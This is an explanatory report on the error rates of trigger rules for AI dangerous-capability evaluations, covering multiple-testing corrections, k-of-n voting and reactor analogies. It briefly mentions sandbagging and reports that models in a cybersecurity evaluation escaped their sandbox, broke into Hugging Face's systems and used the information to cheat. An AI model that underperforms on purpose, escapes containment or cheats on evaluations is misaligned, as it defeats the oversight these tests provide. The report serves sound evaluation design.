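# False alarms and missed triggers when many AI evaluations are run repeatedly

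## What is a trigger rule, and how can it fail?

A trigger rule commits the developer of an artificial intelligence (AI) model to act if tests on the model produce a specified pattern of results. The developer might have to add safeguards, postpone the release or halt training. If the pattern does not appear, the developer may proceed. The tests are dangerous-capability evaluations, which check whether a model could help cause severe harm, for example by coaching a novice toward a biological weapon or breaking into a company's network without human help. Developers run many of these tests and repeat them on each new version of a model. Any test can give a wrong result, and how often such errors lead to a wrong decision depends on the rule that combines the results.

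### From a test score to a decision

CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a 2026 primer from a Washington think tank, calls a capability dangerous when it materially weakens some constraint on a credible path to harm. Tests for such capabilities vary widely in the resources they need. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments*, a report from an association of AI developers, a developer may start with automated question sets, which take days, and compare the new model with an older one already judged safe. If the comparison is inconclusive, the developer can test the model on a "bottleneck", a skill, such as laboratory troubleshooting, that experts think most would-be attackers lack. The most realistic tests simulate part of an attack by having novices attempt a harmless substitute for the task, some with the model's help and some without.

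Each test needs a threshold. For a bottleneck test, expert performance is a natural choice. If novices using the model still do much worse than a trained virologist, the bottleneck remains. Thresholds on scores rest on broader ones in company policies, which describe the capability of concern in words. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, see these capability thresholds as a key trigger for extra safety measures. In principle they would rather set limits on risk itself, meaning the likelihood and severity of harm, but they consider current risk estimates too unreliable to base the decision on.

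In this report, a *test* is one evaluation with a score and a preset threshold, and a score at or above the threshold is a *crossing*. A *suite* is a set of tests used to make one decision. The *trigger fires* when the crossings satisfy the trigger rule; otherwise the outcome is *clearance*. An *any-of* rule fires if at least one test crosses, an *all-of* rule fires only if every test crosses, and a *k-of-n* rule fires if at least k of the n tests cross.

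Evaluators can start testing before a model is finished, because training produces *checkpoints*, saved versions that can be tested like any other model. Some developers are exploring a shortcut in which they test a late checkpoint and then use automated measurements to confirm that the launch version does not differ much from it. The Frontier Model Forum says these techniques are not yet reliable.

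### Two wrong outcomes

Tests provide only evidence of whether a model has the dangerous capability, so their results can be wrong in two ways.

| | Model lacks the dangerous capability | Model has the dangerous capability |
|---|---|---|
| **Trigger fires** | False alarm | Correct alarm |
| **Trigger does not fire** | Correct clearance | Missed trigger |

A false alarm may lead to two more weeks of testing or to a shelved product, depending on what the trigger sets off. A missed trigger lets a dangerous model proceed without the safeguards its developer promised. The Frontier Model Forum notes that developers may deliberately send too many models on for further assessment, because overlooking a harmful capability is worse than running an unnecessary test.

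Each test also has its own error rates. Here, "safe" is shorthand for lacking the capability and "dangerous" for having it. The *per-test false-alarm rate* is the chance that a safe model's result crosses the test's threshold, and the *per-test miss rate* is the chance that a dangerous model's result doesn't.

### Why a single test errs

Random error in a score changes from run to run and shrinks when evaluators average over more runs. Systematic error, such as the error from a badly built test, pushes every run in the same direction, so it remains however many runs they average.

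The most obvious source of random error is the model. Language models pick their words partly by chance, and on a long task a small early difference can lead to a very different attempt. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran several AI agents ten times each on the same 500 programming tasks. The gap between an agent's best and worst runs ranged from 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. One agent scored between 21.4% and 26.4%, so it would have crossed a 25% threshold on some runs but not others. Scores still varied with the "temperature" set to zero, which in theory removes the randomness.

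A small number of tasks adds a further error, because the tasks are only a sample of those that the evaluator might have written. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, calls this data noise and separates it from prediction noise, the variation between a model's answers to the same question. With N tasks and K runs of each, the variance of the average score is

data variance / N + prediction variance / (N × K).

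Suppose a test has 50 tasks drawn at random from a large pool, and the model solves half the tasks in the pool 90% of the time and the other half 10% of the time. The standard error of a single run, its typical distance from the true average, is then 7.1 percentage points. Averaging ten runs of the same 50 tasks reduces it to 5.8 points, but only adding tasks can bring it below 5.7. For an evaluator who keeps reusing them, a sample that happens to be too easy acts like a systematic error.

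NIST's *New Report*, a 2026 announcement from the US standards institute, also distinguishes accuracy on a benchmark's own questions from accuracy on similar questions in general. Estimates of general accuracy are more uncertain, but general accuracy is usually what matters for a trigger rule, since an attacker will not keep to the test set. Realistic tests can also have very few tasks. For example, The Last Ones, a cyberattack simulation from the UK AI Security Institute, is a single long task that evaluators score on 32 steps.

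Graders bring in error of their own. Free-text answers need marking, and the marker is often another language model. In *ShellBench* (2026), a benchmark of everyday tasks for AI agents, the grading model agreed with the consensus of human annotators 89.9% of the time. It passed 12 of the 76 criteria that the humans failed, and it failed 16 of the 202 that they passed. Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, give the arithmetic for such distortions. Applied to success rates, it runs:

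measured rate = wrong-pass rate + (right-pass rate − wrong-pass rate) × true rate.

With ShellBench's grader error rates, a model that truly succeeds on 20% of tasks would score about 31%, and one that succeeds on 90% would score about 84%. ShellBench chose its sample partly by the grader's verdict, so these figures illustrate the effect but do not estimate its size. Repeating the runs corrects neither the overestimate nor the underestimate. Feng and colleagues correct for both by measuring the grader against a small set of human labels, which works as long as the grader's error rates stay the same.

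A grader's error rate may change when the agent it grades changes. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (2026) found that language-model graders wrongly accepted 12.4% of failed attempts on tasks that no other agent had solved, and 23 to 26% on tasks that at least one other agent had solved. The graders were also most likely to accept failures from the strongest agent. The link between wrong acceptances and the number of other agents that solved a task weakened by about half after adjusting for differences between agents and benchmarks, so the size of the effect is uncertain. Still, a developer who checked a grader on last year's model has reason to check it again on a new one.

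Weak elicitation, the failure to draw out what a model can do, is probably the most serious systematic error behind missed triggers. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) gives an example. In a test of hacking skill, GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5% of a class of memory flaws. Other researchers then gave the same model a better scaffold, the software that supplies a model with tools and organizes its work, and it exploited 71% on a single attempt and 100% with several.

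A model's score also depends on how much compute it can use. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) varied how many tokens (word fragments) a model could read and write per attempt in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*. Raising the limit from 1 million to 10 million tokens raised scores on FrontierMath, a set of expert-level mathematics problems, by 11.7 points on average, though the gain varied widely between models. On the software tasks of SWE-Bench Pro, nearly doubling an already large limit added only 0.3 points. On a set of hacking challenges, all ten models were still improving at the cap of 50 million tokens. Newer models also reached higher scores when the limit was large, so a test with a fixed, modest limit may underestimate each new generation of models by more than the last.

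Outside evaluators often face tighter limits than the developer's own staff. In *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) argue that restricted access and short deadlines weaken these evaluations, and that wider access can reduce false negatives. Safety training can make a model refuse tasks it is able to do, so some developers keep low-refusal versions for testing. A model might also underperform on purpose, which is called sandbagging. Barnett and Thiergart conclude that tests can establish a lower bound on a model's capabilities but not an upper bound.

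Systematic error can also inflate a score, for example when test questions leak into the training data or the model cheats. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models in an internal cybersecurity evaluation had escaped their isolated environment and broken into Hugging Face's systems. According to CSIS, the models obtained information there that helped them cheat on the test. Their score no longer measured what the evaluators intended, although the break-in was itself strong evidence of hacking ability.

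Finally, a trigger rule can fail even when the score is measured perfectly, because its threshold only approximates the point at which a model becomes dangerous. In a study reported by CSIS, non-experts with an AI model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. In a laboratory trial with 153 participants, models from mid-2025 had no significant effect on whether people completed the multistage work, though a trial of that size can miss a modest effect. A threshold on written protocols and a threshold on laboratory success could therefore give opposite results for similar models, and rerunning either test would not show which threshold is closer to the real danger. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) calls capability an imperfect proxy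 for risk and advises developers to build a margin of safety into their thresholds. A margin reduces missed triggers but increases false alarms.

### Safe until shown dangerous, or dangerous until shown safe

A statistical test starts from a default hypothesis and rejects it only if the data contradict it strongly enough. For a dangerous capability, the default can be "safe until shown dangerous" or "dangerous until shown safe", and the same middling score leads to opposite decisions depending on which default is used.

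Suppose that experts consider a model dangerous if it can solve at least 40% of a class of hacking tasks. The test has 50 such tasks, and the developer accepts at most a 5% chance of wrongly abandoning the default. Under "safe until shown dangerous", the developer may call the model dangerous only if it solves at least 27 tasks. Under "dangerous until shown safe", the developer may call it safe only if it solves no more than 13, so 14 or more sets off an alarm. A model that solves 18 is therefore cleared under the first default but sets off an alarm under the second.

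Lowering the threshold from 27 to 14 makes missed triggers rarer but false alarms more common. A model that can solve half of all such tasks, and is therefore dangerous, stays below 27 about 66% of the time but almost never stays below 14. A model that can solve only 30%, and is therefore safe, reaches 14 about 67% of the time.

Test size also affects the two rules differently. With ten tasks and the same 5% standard, "safe until shown dangerous" lets the dangerous model through about 95% of the time, while "dangerous until shown safe" stops the safe one about 85% of the time. A developer who wants clearance therefore benefits from a small test under the first rule but not under the second. This is a good argument for the second, stricter default, and Raman and colleagues favor an "affirmative safety" approach, which puts the burden of proof on the developer. But the stricter default offers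 less protection against weak elicitation, because a poorly elicited model scores low and a low score counts as proof of safety.

The choice of default also determines which mistake counts as a false positive. Statisticians use that term, or "Type I error", for wrongly rejecting the default. Pollanen (2026), in *The Price of Correlated Tests*, an analysis of how strict a test suite for model releases should be, calls failing a good model a Type I error and missing a bad one a Type II error. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, likewise starts from acceptable risk. Feng and colleagues start from the hypothesis that the model's failure rate is too high, so their Type I error is certifying an unsafe model. A promised "false-positive rate of 5%" may therefore limit false alarms in one analysis and missed triggers in another. The terms "false alarm" and "missed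 trigger" each keep the same meaning under either default.

### An example with twenty tests

Suppose a developer has twenty tests for the same dangerous capability. Each has a false-alarm rate of 5% and a miss rate of 30%, so a safe model has a 5% chance of crossing the threshold on any given test, and a dangerous model has a 70% chance.

Pollanen chose these numbers for illustration and did not measure them on a real suite. In Pollanen's wording, a model "passes" a test when the test finds no flaw, which corresponds to not crossing. It seems plausible that misses outnumber false alarms in dangerous-capability tests, because weak elicitation often hides what a model can do. The rates for a real suite could be quite different, and estimating them would require models whose capabilities the developer already knows.

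All twenty tests must measure the same capability. If a rule required both a biology test and a hacking test to cross their thresholds, it would clear a model that was dangerous in only one of the two fields. Pollanen likewise argues that release requirements that are each mandatory belong in separate checks.

Given these rates, a safe model crosses an average of one test in twenty, and a dangerous model crosses fourteen in twenty. Results for individual models vary around these averages, and they vary more if the tests tend to err together than if they err independently. The rates alone don't give the chance that a model which crosses a test is dangerous, because that also depends on how common dangerous models are among those tested.

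## How fast do false alarms grow as tests are added?

A safe model crosses the threshold on one of the twenty example tests on average, so a developer who raises an alarm when a model crosses any threshold in the suite will raise a false alarm on most safe models.

The exact chance is easy to work out if the tests err independently. If each test has a false-alarm rate of a, a safe model stays below any one threshold with probability 1 − a. It stays below all n thresholds with probability (1 − a)^n, so the chance of at least one crossing is

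1 − (1 − a)^n.

Statisticians call this the *family-wise error rate*, the chance of at least one false positive in a set, or "family", of tests. Under an any-of rule it is the false-alarm rate of the whole procedure. With a = 5%, it grows like this:

| Number of tests | Chance that a safe model crosses at least one | Average number of crossings |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 0.05 |
| 5 | 23% | 0.25 |
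| 20 | 64% | 1 |
| 100 | 99.4% | 5 |

With 14 independent tests, each with a 5% false alarm rate, at least one false alarm is more likely than not. The chance is lower than the table shows if the tests tend to raise false alarms together, and it stays at 5% if they always do. Whatever the correlation, it cannot exceed the number of tests times the false alarm rate of each (n × a).

The formula also assumes that each test's false-alarm rate is 5%. If a lenient grader raises that rate to 10%, the chance of at least one false alarm in twenty tests is 88%. In *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, Arawjo (2026) simulated experiments graded by a language model. On rating scales, the risk of a false positive was highest when the grader's agreement with humans was between 0.80 and 0.90, a range researchers usually call "almost perfect". Correcting for the number of tests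 does not fix this kind of error.

### Four corrections on one set of results

The usual way to limit the growth in false alarms is to make each test stricter. Comparing the standard procedures for this is easier if scores are converted into *p-values*. A p-value is the chance that a model just on the safe side of the line would score at least as high as the tested model did. At the 5% level, a test crosses the line if its p-value is 0.05 or less. Suppose five tests, A to E, give p-values of 0.004, 0.011, 0.028, 0.045 and 0.400. Without correction, the first four cross.

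Under the Bonferroni correction, the developer divides the permitted error by the number of tests, so a test crosses only if its p-value is at most 0.05 / 5 = 0.01. Only A crosses. The chance of any false crossing is at most 5%, however the tests are correlated, because it cannot exceed the sum of the five 1% chances.

With the Šidák correction, the developer solves 1 − (1 − a)^5 = 0.05 for the per-test threshold a, which gives 0.0102, slightly above Bonferroni's 0.01. Again, only A crosses the threshold. The 5% guarantee is exact for independent tests but can fail if one test tends to err when another doesn't.

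In **Holm's procedure**, the developer sorts the p-values and compares the smallest with 0.05 / 5, the next with 0.05 / 4 and so on, stopping at the first failure. A crosses its limit of 0.01 and B crosses its limit of 0.0125, but C fails at 0.0167, so the procedure stops there. The limit can loosen after A because, if A's crossing is genuine, only four tests remain that could cross falsely. Holm's procedure gives the same guarantee as Bonferroni's under any correlation between the tests, and it never finds fewer crossings.

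Under **Benjamini-Hochberg**, the developer sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and gives each a limit of its rank × 0.05 / 5, so the limits are 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.05. The largest p-value that meets its limit crosses, and so does every smaller one. C meets its limit of 0.03 and D misses 0.04, so A, B and C cross. If B's p-value had been 0.025, above its limit of 0.02, B would still have crossed because C did. This procedure limits the *false discovery rate*, the average share of crossings that are false, to 5%. The guarantee holds for independent tests and for some forms of positive correlation.

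| Test | p-value | No correction | Bonferroni | Šidák | Holm | Benjamini-Hochberg |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.004 | crosses | crosses | crosses | crosses | crosses |
| B | 0.011 | crosses | – | – | crosses | crosses |
| C | 0.028 | crosses | – | – | – | crosses |
| D | 0.045 | crosses | – | – | – | – |
| E | 0.400 | – | – | – | – | – |

Under an any-of rule, the trigger fires with either Holm or Bonferroni exactly when the smallest p-value is at most 0.05 / n. Holm can find more crossings, but these only help a developer who wants to know which tests crossed.

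Benjamini-Hochberg can fire the trigger when the other two do not, for example when two of five tests have p-values of 0.018. Despite this extra sensitivity, a safe model's chance of a false alarm is still at most 5% if all the tests measure one capability and err independently. Every crossing by a safe model is false, so the share of crossings that are false is 100% when there are any and zero when there are none. The average of that share, which Benjamini-Hochberg limits to 5%, therefore equals the chance of a false alarm.

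### Screening and pausing

When a suite covers several capabilities and the model has some of them, false alarms can be a small share of all alarms on average while the chance of at least one false alarm is much higher. Suppose a developer screens for twenty capabilities, with one test for each, and the model has ten of them. Those ten tests give tiny p-values. Benjamini-Hochberg at the 5% level then flags an eleventh capability if its p-value is below 11 × 0.05 / 20, or 0.0275. The chance of a false alarm on at least one of the ten absent capabilities is therefore at least 24%, even though only 2.5% of alarms are false on average.

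Whether that is acceptable depends on what a crossing triggers. If it sends the capability to a more realistic test, the developer wastes only about one follow-up in forty. If it suspends the model's use in a whole field, the developer has at least a 24% chance of imposing a needless suspension, and the ten justified suspensions don't offset that harm. Limiting the share of false crossings therefore suits a screening stage, where each false crossing wastes one follow-up, but for suspensions the developer needs to limit the chance of even one false crossing.

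A screening stage may not need a correction for multiple tests. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from a group of government-backed evaluators called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, describes automated tests as particularly valuable for setting a baseline or screening, alongside periodic human review. Drug regulators have long treated similar screens leniently. *Points to Consider on Multiplicity Issues in Clinical Trials* (2002), from the European medicines regulator (EMEA), requires control of the family-wise error rate when a company wants to claim that a drug works. But when many tests are used to flag possible harms, it calls adjustment "counterproductive". Benda's *Regulatory issues with multiplicity* (2017) makes the same point and adds that safety conclusions are different in kind because the regulator aims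 to show the absence of harm.

Crossing the threshold on a dangerous-capability test is more like finding a possible side effect of a drug than claiming the drug has a benefit, which favors leniency. But a drug reviewer who sees a flag considers how plausible it is, given what is known about the drug, before acting. A trigger rule that commits the developer to a pause doesn't allow that step unless the developer writes it into the rule.

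### What a correction costs in missed triggers

A stricter test misses more dangerous models. If scores are normally distributed, with the same spread for safe and dangerous models, a test at the 5% level has its threshold 1.64 standard deviations above the safe average. If that test misses 30% of dangerous models, their average is 0.52 standard deviations above the threshold, or 2.17 above the safe average. A Bonferroni correction for twenty tests lowers the level to 0.25% and raises the threshold to 2.81 standard deviations above the safe average. The dangerous average is now 0.64 below the threshold, so the test misses 74% of dangerous models.

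How much the correction raises the chance of missing a dangerous model depends on how many of the tests can detect the danger. If all twenty can, and they err independently, the correction barely raises it. The chance that a dangerous model passes every test is 0.74^20, or about 0.2%. If only five can, perhaps because the model has mastered one technique and not others, the chance of missing it is 21% with the correction and 0.1% without. If only one can, the chance is 70% with the correction and 11% without.

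The 11% miss rate makes the suite look better than it is. The relevant test alone misses 30% of such models, and the suite misses fewer only because one of the nineteen irrelevant tests may cross its threshold by chance. A developer who investigated that crossing would find nothing behind it and might clear the model.

Tests that count passes on a limited number of tasks can lose more sensitivity than the normal calculation suggests. In the earlier test of 50 hacking tasks, a model had to solve 27 to cross the threshold at the 5% level under "safe until shown dangerous". At the 0.25% level it has to solve 31, because a threshold of 30 would allow slightly too many false alarms. The test then misses a model that can solve half of all such tasks 94% of the time, up from 66%. Because the threshold must be a whole number of tasks, the actual false-alarm rate is 0.14%, so the developer gives up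 more sensitivity than the correction requires.

Adding tasks to each test can restore the lost sensitivity. In the normal calculation, each test needs about 2.4 times as many tasks to return to a 30% miss rate at the stricter level, if all the noise comes from the choice of tasks. That is feasible for automated question sets but hard for a laboratory trial with human volunteers.

Averaging the scores into one composite avoids the need to correct for multiple tests, since the developer then runs only one. IES's *Guidelines for Multiple Testing in Impact Evaluations* (2008), written for US education research, recommends this for outcomes that share a common underlying factor. With twenty independent tests that can all detect the danger, a composite almost never misses a dangerous model. If only one can, the other nineteen dilute its signal, and the composite misses about 88% of dangerous models,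 compared with 74% for that test alone with a Bonferroni correction. A composite therefore suits tests that are nearly interchangeable and is a poor choice for a suite that covers many different routes to harm.

### Evidence from comparisons between models

Several studies in 2026 measured these effects on AI evaluations. They all compared models with each other, whereas a trigger rule compares one model with a danger threshold.

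Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, simulated four equally able models answering the same 400 questions. Four models make six pairs, so an analyst who tests every pair at the 5% level has six chances to report a difference that does not exist. At least one false difference appeared in 19.2% of 2,000 replications. The rate would be 26.5% if the tests were independent, but the comparisons overlap, so a model that happens to score well looks better than all three others at once. The Bonferroni correction reduced the simulated rate to 4.2%.

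The same paper compared six real models of similar ability on 1,497 questions from MMLU-Pro, a broad knowledge benchmark. Of the 15 pairs, five differed significantly before correction and three after it. One of those three differences was so close to the significance threshold that it was no longer significant under a different but equally defensible analysis.

*evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) reanalyzed a published ranking of nine models on MMLU, an older benchmark with 14,042 questions. After Holm's correction for comparing all 36 pairs of models, three of the eight gaps between neighbors in the ranking were not significant. These gaps, of 0.8, 1.0 and 1.3 percentage points, would each have been significant at the 5% level if tested alone. The analysis may have missed real differences, because the published averages did not allow it to match the models' answers question by question. Matching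 could only have reduced the number of nonsignificant gaps.

For evaluations with fewer than 100 items, Arawjo ran simulations to choose default methods for evalstats, a software package. The resulting advice is:

- For confidence intervals that must all hold at once, use Šidák's correction.
- For p-values with fewer than 30 items, use Shaffer's procedure, a refinement of Holm's that exploits logical links between comparisons. If models X and Y are equally good, for example, and so are Y and Z, then X and Z must be too.
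- For p-values with 30 items or more, use the Romano-Wolf procedure, which estimates from the data how the comparisons are correlated and corrects less when they overlap. The exception is pass/fail data in which any model has fewer than five of its rarer outcome, where Shaffer's procedure is safer.
- With fewer than 15 items, report no statistics.

The simulations also show that the simple corrections are stricter than intended in small samples. On pass/fail data with 15 items, Bonferroni and Holm produced a false positive in only 0.2% of cases, although they allow up to 5%. With 100 items, they did so in 2.6% of cases. Across all sample sizes, Bonferroni identified the truly best model 21% of the time, Holm 22% and Benjamini-Hochberg 26%. All three usually failed, and the choice between them made comparatively little difference.

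The general pattern carries over to trigger rules. False positives increase with the number of comparisons, overlap between comparisons slows the growth, and corrections on small pass/fail tests are stricter than they look. The figure of 0.192 does not carry over, because it depends on how pairs of models overlap. The recommended procedures do not automatically transfer either. Tests of one model against separate thresholds usually lack the logical links that give Shaffer's procedure its advantage. Romano-Wolf, as evalstats uses it, estimates the correlation from items that all the models answered, but a biology test and a hacking test have no items in common. For a suite of danger thresholds, Holm or Bonferroni is the safer default unless the developer has good evidence of how the tests are correlated.

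Missing a real difference is also more serious for a trigger rule than for a ranking. A ranking with too few significant gaps is merely uninformative, but a trigger rule that requires equally strong evidence of a difference misses dangerous models.

### Which tests belong in one family?

Every correction depends on n, the number of tests, so the developer has to decide which tests to count together. Rubin (2024), in *Inconsistent Multiple Testing Corrections*, argues that this depends on the conclusion being drawn. If a researcher will draw one conclusion from at least one significant result among twenty tests, the tests form a family and need a correction. If the researcher draws twenty separate conclusions, each from its own test, each has a 5% error rate and needs no correction. There is still a 64% chance that at least one of them is wrong, but no conclusion the researcher draws has that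 error rate, so correcting for it only makes the tests less sensitive.

For a trigger rule, the conclusion is the response. Suppose a developer has twenty tests in each of three domains, such as biology, hacking and autonomous operation, and releases four models a year. If a biology crossing leads only to biological safeguards, and likewise for the other two, each domain is a family of twenty. If any crossing delays the release, all sixty tests belong together. Using the same normal calculation as before, the choice has large effects:

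| Family | Tests | Chance of at least one false crossing, uncorrected | Level per test with Bonferroni | Miss rate per test at that level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single test | 1 | 5% | 5% | 30% |
| Domain | 20 | 64% | 0.25% | 74% |
| Release | 60 | 95% | 0.083% | 84% |
| Year | 240 | more than 99.9% | 0.021% | 91% |

A year's tests are a poor choice of family to correct together, because the threshold in January would depend on how many models the developer expected to release by December, even though no decision in January depends on those later results. If the concern is yearly disruption, counting expected false alarms is simpler. A developer who tests four models a year, all of them safe, and holds each of the three domains to a 5% false-alarm rate should expect 3 × 4 × 0.05 = 0.6 false alarms a year, or three every five years. Management can then decide whether that is tolerable. Testing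 many checkpoints of each model would increase the expected number.

IES recommends a similar structure for education studies. It advises researchers to use theory to group outcomes into domains before they see the data, and not to apply corrections blindly to all outcomes together. They need to correct across domains when asking whether the program had an effect on any domain, but not when asking whether it had an effect on each domain.

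The same logic exempts rules that require every test to cross its threshold, because a single chance result can't fire the trigger. EMEA concludes this for drugs that must succeed on several measures at once, and *Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics* (2024) does so for software releases. *p-Hacking Inflates Type I Error Rates in the Error Statistical Approach* (2026) adds that researchers may even relax the individual tests in such cases, to recover some of the sensitivity lost by requiring all of them to cross.

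If a developer presumes that a model is dangerous until shown safe, every test must rule out danger before the model is cleared. A 5% limit on missed triggers for each test then also holds for the whole set without correction, provided that at least one test captures the danger. False alarms still accumulate, however. If each test has a 10% chance of failing to clear a safe model, at least one of twenty independent tests will fail to clear it 88% of the time.

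A correction has to cover every comparison an analyst makes, including unreported ones. Chandrahas therefore corrected for all 36 pairs, although the question concerned only eight. In dangerous-capability testing, the unreported comparisons are often elicitation attempts. An evaluator who tries ten prompts and keeps the best score has given the model ten chances to cross the threshold. Taking the best score is a reasonable defense against weak elicitation, but the threshold should then allow for the best of ten. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science asks evaluators to document each change they make, which would let others count the attempts.

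The developer should fix the family of tests and the correction procedure before testing starts. EMEA asks for this because different valid methods can lead to different conclusions, so a company could otherwise pick the one that suits it. A drug company gains from correcting too little, since a false positive helps to sell the drug, but an AI developer who wants to release a model gains from correcting too much, which makes missed triggers more likely. Adding eighty irrelevant tests to a suite of twenty would make the suite look more thorough, but it would also cut the Bonferroni level from 0.25% to 0.05% and raise the miss rate of each original test from 74% to 87%.

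## Should one crossing be enough, or several?

A developer can reduce false alarms by requiring more than one crossing, without making any test stricter. Whether that is safe depends on what the tests measure.

### Counting crossings

Engineers who combine readings from many sensors face the same choice. *A Game-Theoretic Approach for Adversarial Information Fusion in Distributed Sensor Networks* (Kallas, 2025) gives the formulas for sensors that err independently. Let a be the per-test false-alarm rate, b the per-test miss rate, and C(n, i) the number of ways to choose i tests out of n.

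| Rule | Chance of a false alarm | Chance of a missed trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Any-of | 1 − (1 − a)^n | b^n |
| All-of | a^n | 1 − (1 − b)^n |
| k-of-n | Sum of C(n, i) × a^i × (1 − a)^(n − i) for i from k to n | Sum of C(n, i) × (1 − b)^i × b^(n − i) for i from 0 to k − 1 |

Each term in the last row is the chance of exactly i crossings. The false-alarm formula adds the terms for counts that fire the trigger, and the missed-trigger formula adds the terms for counts that don't. Any-of and all-of are the special cases k = 1 and k = n.

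For the twenty example tests, with a = 5% and b = 30%, the formulas give:

| Crossings required | False alarm | Missed trigger |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (any-of) | 64% | 3 in 100 billion |
| 2 | 26% | 2 in a billion |
| 3 | 7.5% | 4 in 100 million |
| 5 | 0.26% | 6 in a million |
| 10 | 1 in 90 million | 1.7% |
| 20 (all-of) | almost never | 99.9% |

The figure of 4 in 100 million is not credible because it assumes that each test misses a capability independently, whereas weak elicitation tends to hide it from all of them. If the tests' errors are moderately correlated, Pollanen estimates that the same rule has a miss rate of nearly 1 in 100.

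The table is still a fair guide to how the rules differ. All-of misses nearly every dangerous model, since such a model has less than a 1 in 1,000 chance of crossing the threshold on all twenty tests, while any-of raises too many false alarms. Requiring any number of crossings from four to ten keeps both the false alarm rate and the miss rate below 2%. If the tests err independently and the developer requires a fixed share of them to cross, between 5% and 70%, both rates shrink toward zero as tests are added. Under any-of or all-of, adding tests drives one of the two rates toward 100%.

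### Repeated measurements and separate dangers

Requiring several crossings makes sense when the tests all measure the same capability. A model with that capability should cross most of them, so a single crossing is probably a false alarm. But when each test guards against a different danger, a model that is dangerous in only one way should cross only one test, and requiring several crossings would miss it.

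Suppose the twenty tests cover twenty different dangers and the model has one of them. The three-of-twenty rule then misses that danger 81% of the time. Improving the relevant test barely helps. Even if that test always detected the danger, the rule would still miss it 75% of the time, because it also requires at least two false crossings among the other nineteen tests.

The developer can avoid this by using a k-of-n rule within each capability and an any-of rule across capabilities. Suppose the twenty tests cover five capabilities, with four tests each, and the trigger fires if at least two of the four tests for any one capability cross. A group of four tests gives a false alarm 1.4% of the time and misses the capability 8.4% of the time. With five independent groups, a model that has none of the capabilities sets off a false alarm with probability 1 − (1 − 0.014)^5, or 6.8%. The next table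 compares this rule with others that use the same twenty tests.

| Rule | False alarm, model with none of the five capabilities | Missed trigger, model with exactly one |
|---|---|---|
| Any of the 20 | 64% | 0.4% |
| 2 of the 20 | 26% | 4% |
| 3 of the 20 | 7.5% | 19% |
| 2 of 4 in any capability | 6.8% | 7.9% |
| 3 of 4 in any capability | 0.2% | 35% |

Two-of-four nesting produces fewer false alarms and missed triggers than a flat three-of-twenty rule because it triggers only when crossings cluster in one group. Its miss rate is 7.9% rather than 8.4% because one of the other four groups occasionally triggers by chance. Nesting also shows which danger is involved, so the developer knows which safeguards to add.

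With nesting, a correction for multiple tests has to count the five groups instead of the twenty tests, because false alarms now accumulate over groups. Doubling the number of capabilities to ten would raise the chance of a false alarm to 13%. Adding tests within each group lowers that chance if the developer also raises k. With eight tests for each of the five capabilities and three crossings required, the false-alarm rate falls to 2.9% and the miss rate to 1.1%, again assuming independence.

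The hard part is deciding which tests belong together. A useful check is whether a model could be dangerous in the way the group is meant to detect and still lack the ability that one of its tests measures. For example, a "cyber" group might contain one test of finding software flaws and another of writing deceptive emails. A model could be dangerous at either without the other, so requiring both to cross would repeat the flat rule's mistake on a smaller scale. Splitting the group too finely is also a problem, because a group with a single test has no protection against an accidental crossing.

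### Two of four reactor channels

*Reactor Protective System (RPS) Instrumentation*, a 2001 text from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, describes how a nuclear reactor shuts itself down automatically. Four identical channels monitor each quantity that can directly trigger a shutdown, and the control rods fall into the core if two of the four readings exceed their limit. A single faulty channel therefore can't cause a needless shutdown or prevent a necessary one. The two channels must be monitoring the same quantity, so one high pressure reading and one abnormal temperature reading don't trigger a shutdown together, but two channels for any one quantity are enough.

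The regulator has also settled what happens when a channel is missing. Technicians can bypass it, which leaves a two-of-three rule. They can also set it to "tripped" during a test, according to NRC's *Westinghouse Technology Systems Manual*, and any one of the remaining three will then shut down the reactor. AI developers need a similar provision for a test that breaks or isn't finished in time. If one of the twenty example tests is missing, dropping it from the three-of-twenty rule gives a false-alarm rate of 6.7%. Counting it as a crossing raises the rate to 25%. Unless the rule specifies which option applies, people will choose after seeing the other nineteen results.

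The comparison with reactors doesn't show that AI tests should use a two-of-four rule. The rule rarely fails with reliable sensors, but with the example tests it misses 8.4% of dangerous models. A model can also score low on every test at once if its capabilities are poorly elicited, whereas a reactor's pressure readings don't depend on elicitation. The reactor's channels are also much more independent than AI tests usually are. According to the manual, the channels have separate wiring, equipment racks and power sources, while AI tests may share a scaffold, a grader and the staff who wrote the prompts.

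Even with this separation, several similar components can fail together. In *Reliability Study*, Eide, Beck and colleagues (1998) analyzed failures at American Westinghouse reactors from 1984 to 1995 and estimated that the automatic system would fail about twice in 100,000 demands. They attributed about 95% of that risk to these common-cause failures. Voting among channels had removed most of the risk from single faults, but not the risk from shared ones.

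### Dangers that need a combination

Some capabilities are dangerous only together. Suppose an attack requires a model both to break into a network and to move through it undetected, and neither skill is much use alone. An all-of rule, which requires a crossing on both skills, is right here because a model with only one of them can't carry out the attack.

Each skill still needs its own group of tests, but the rule within each group changes. If each skill has four tests and a two-of-four rule, the procedure misses 16% of models that have both skills, because a miss in either group stops the trigger from firing. Switching to an any-of rule within each group reduces that to 1.6%. A model with neither skill then sets off a false alarm only 3.4% of the time, because both groups would have to err. But a model with exactly one skill sets off a false alarm 18% of the time, so the any-of rule works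 best if such models are rare.

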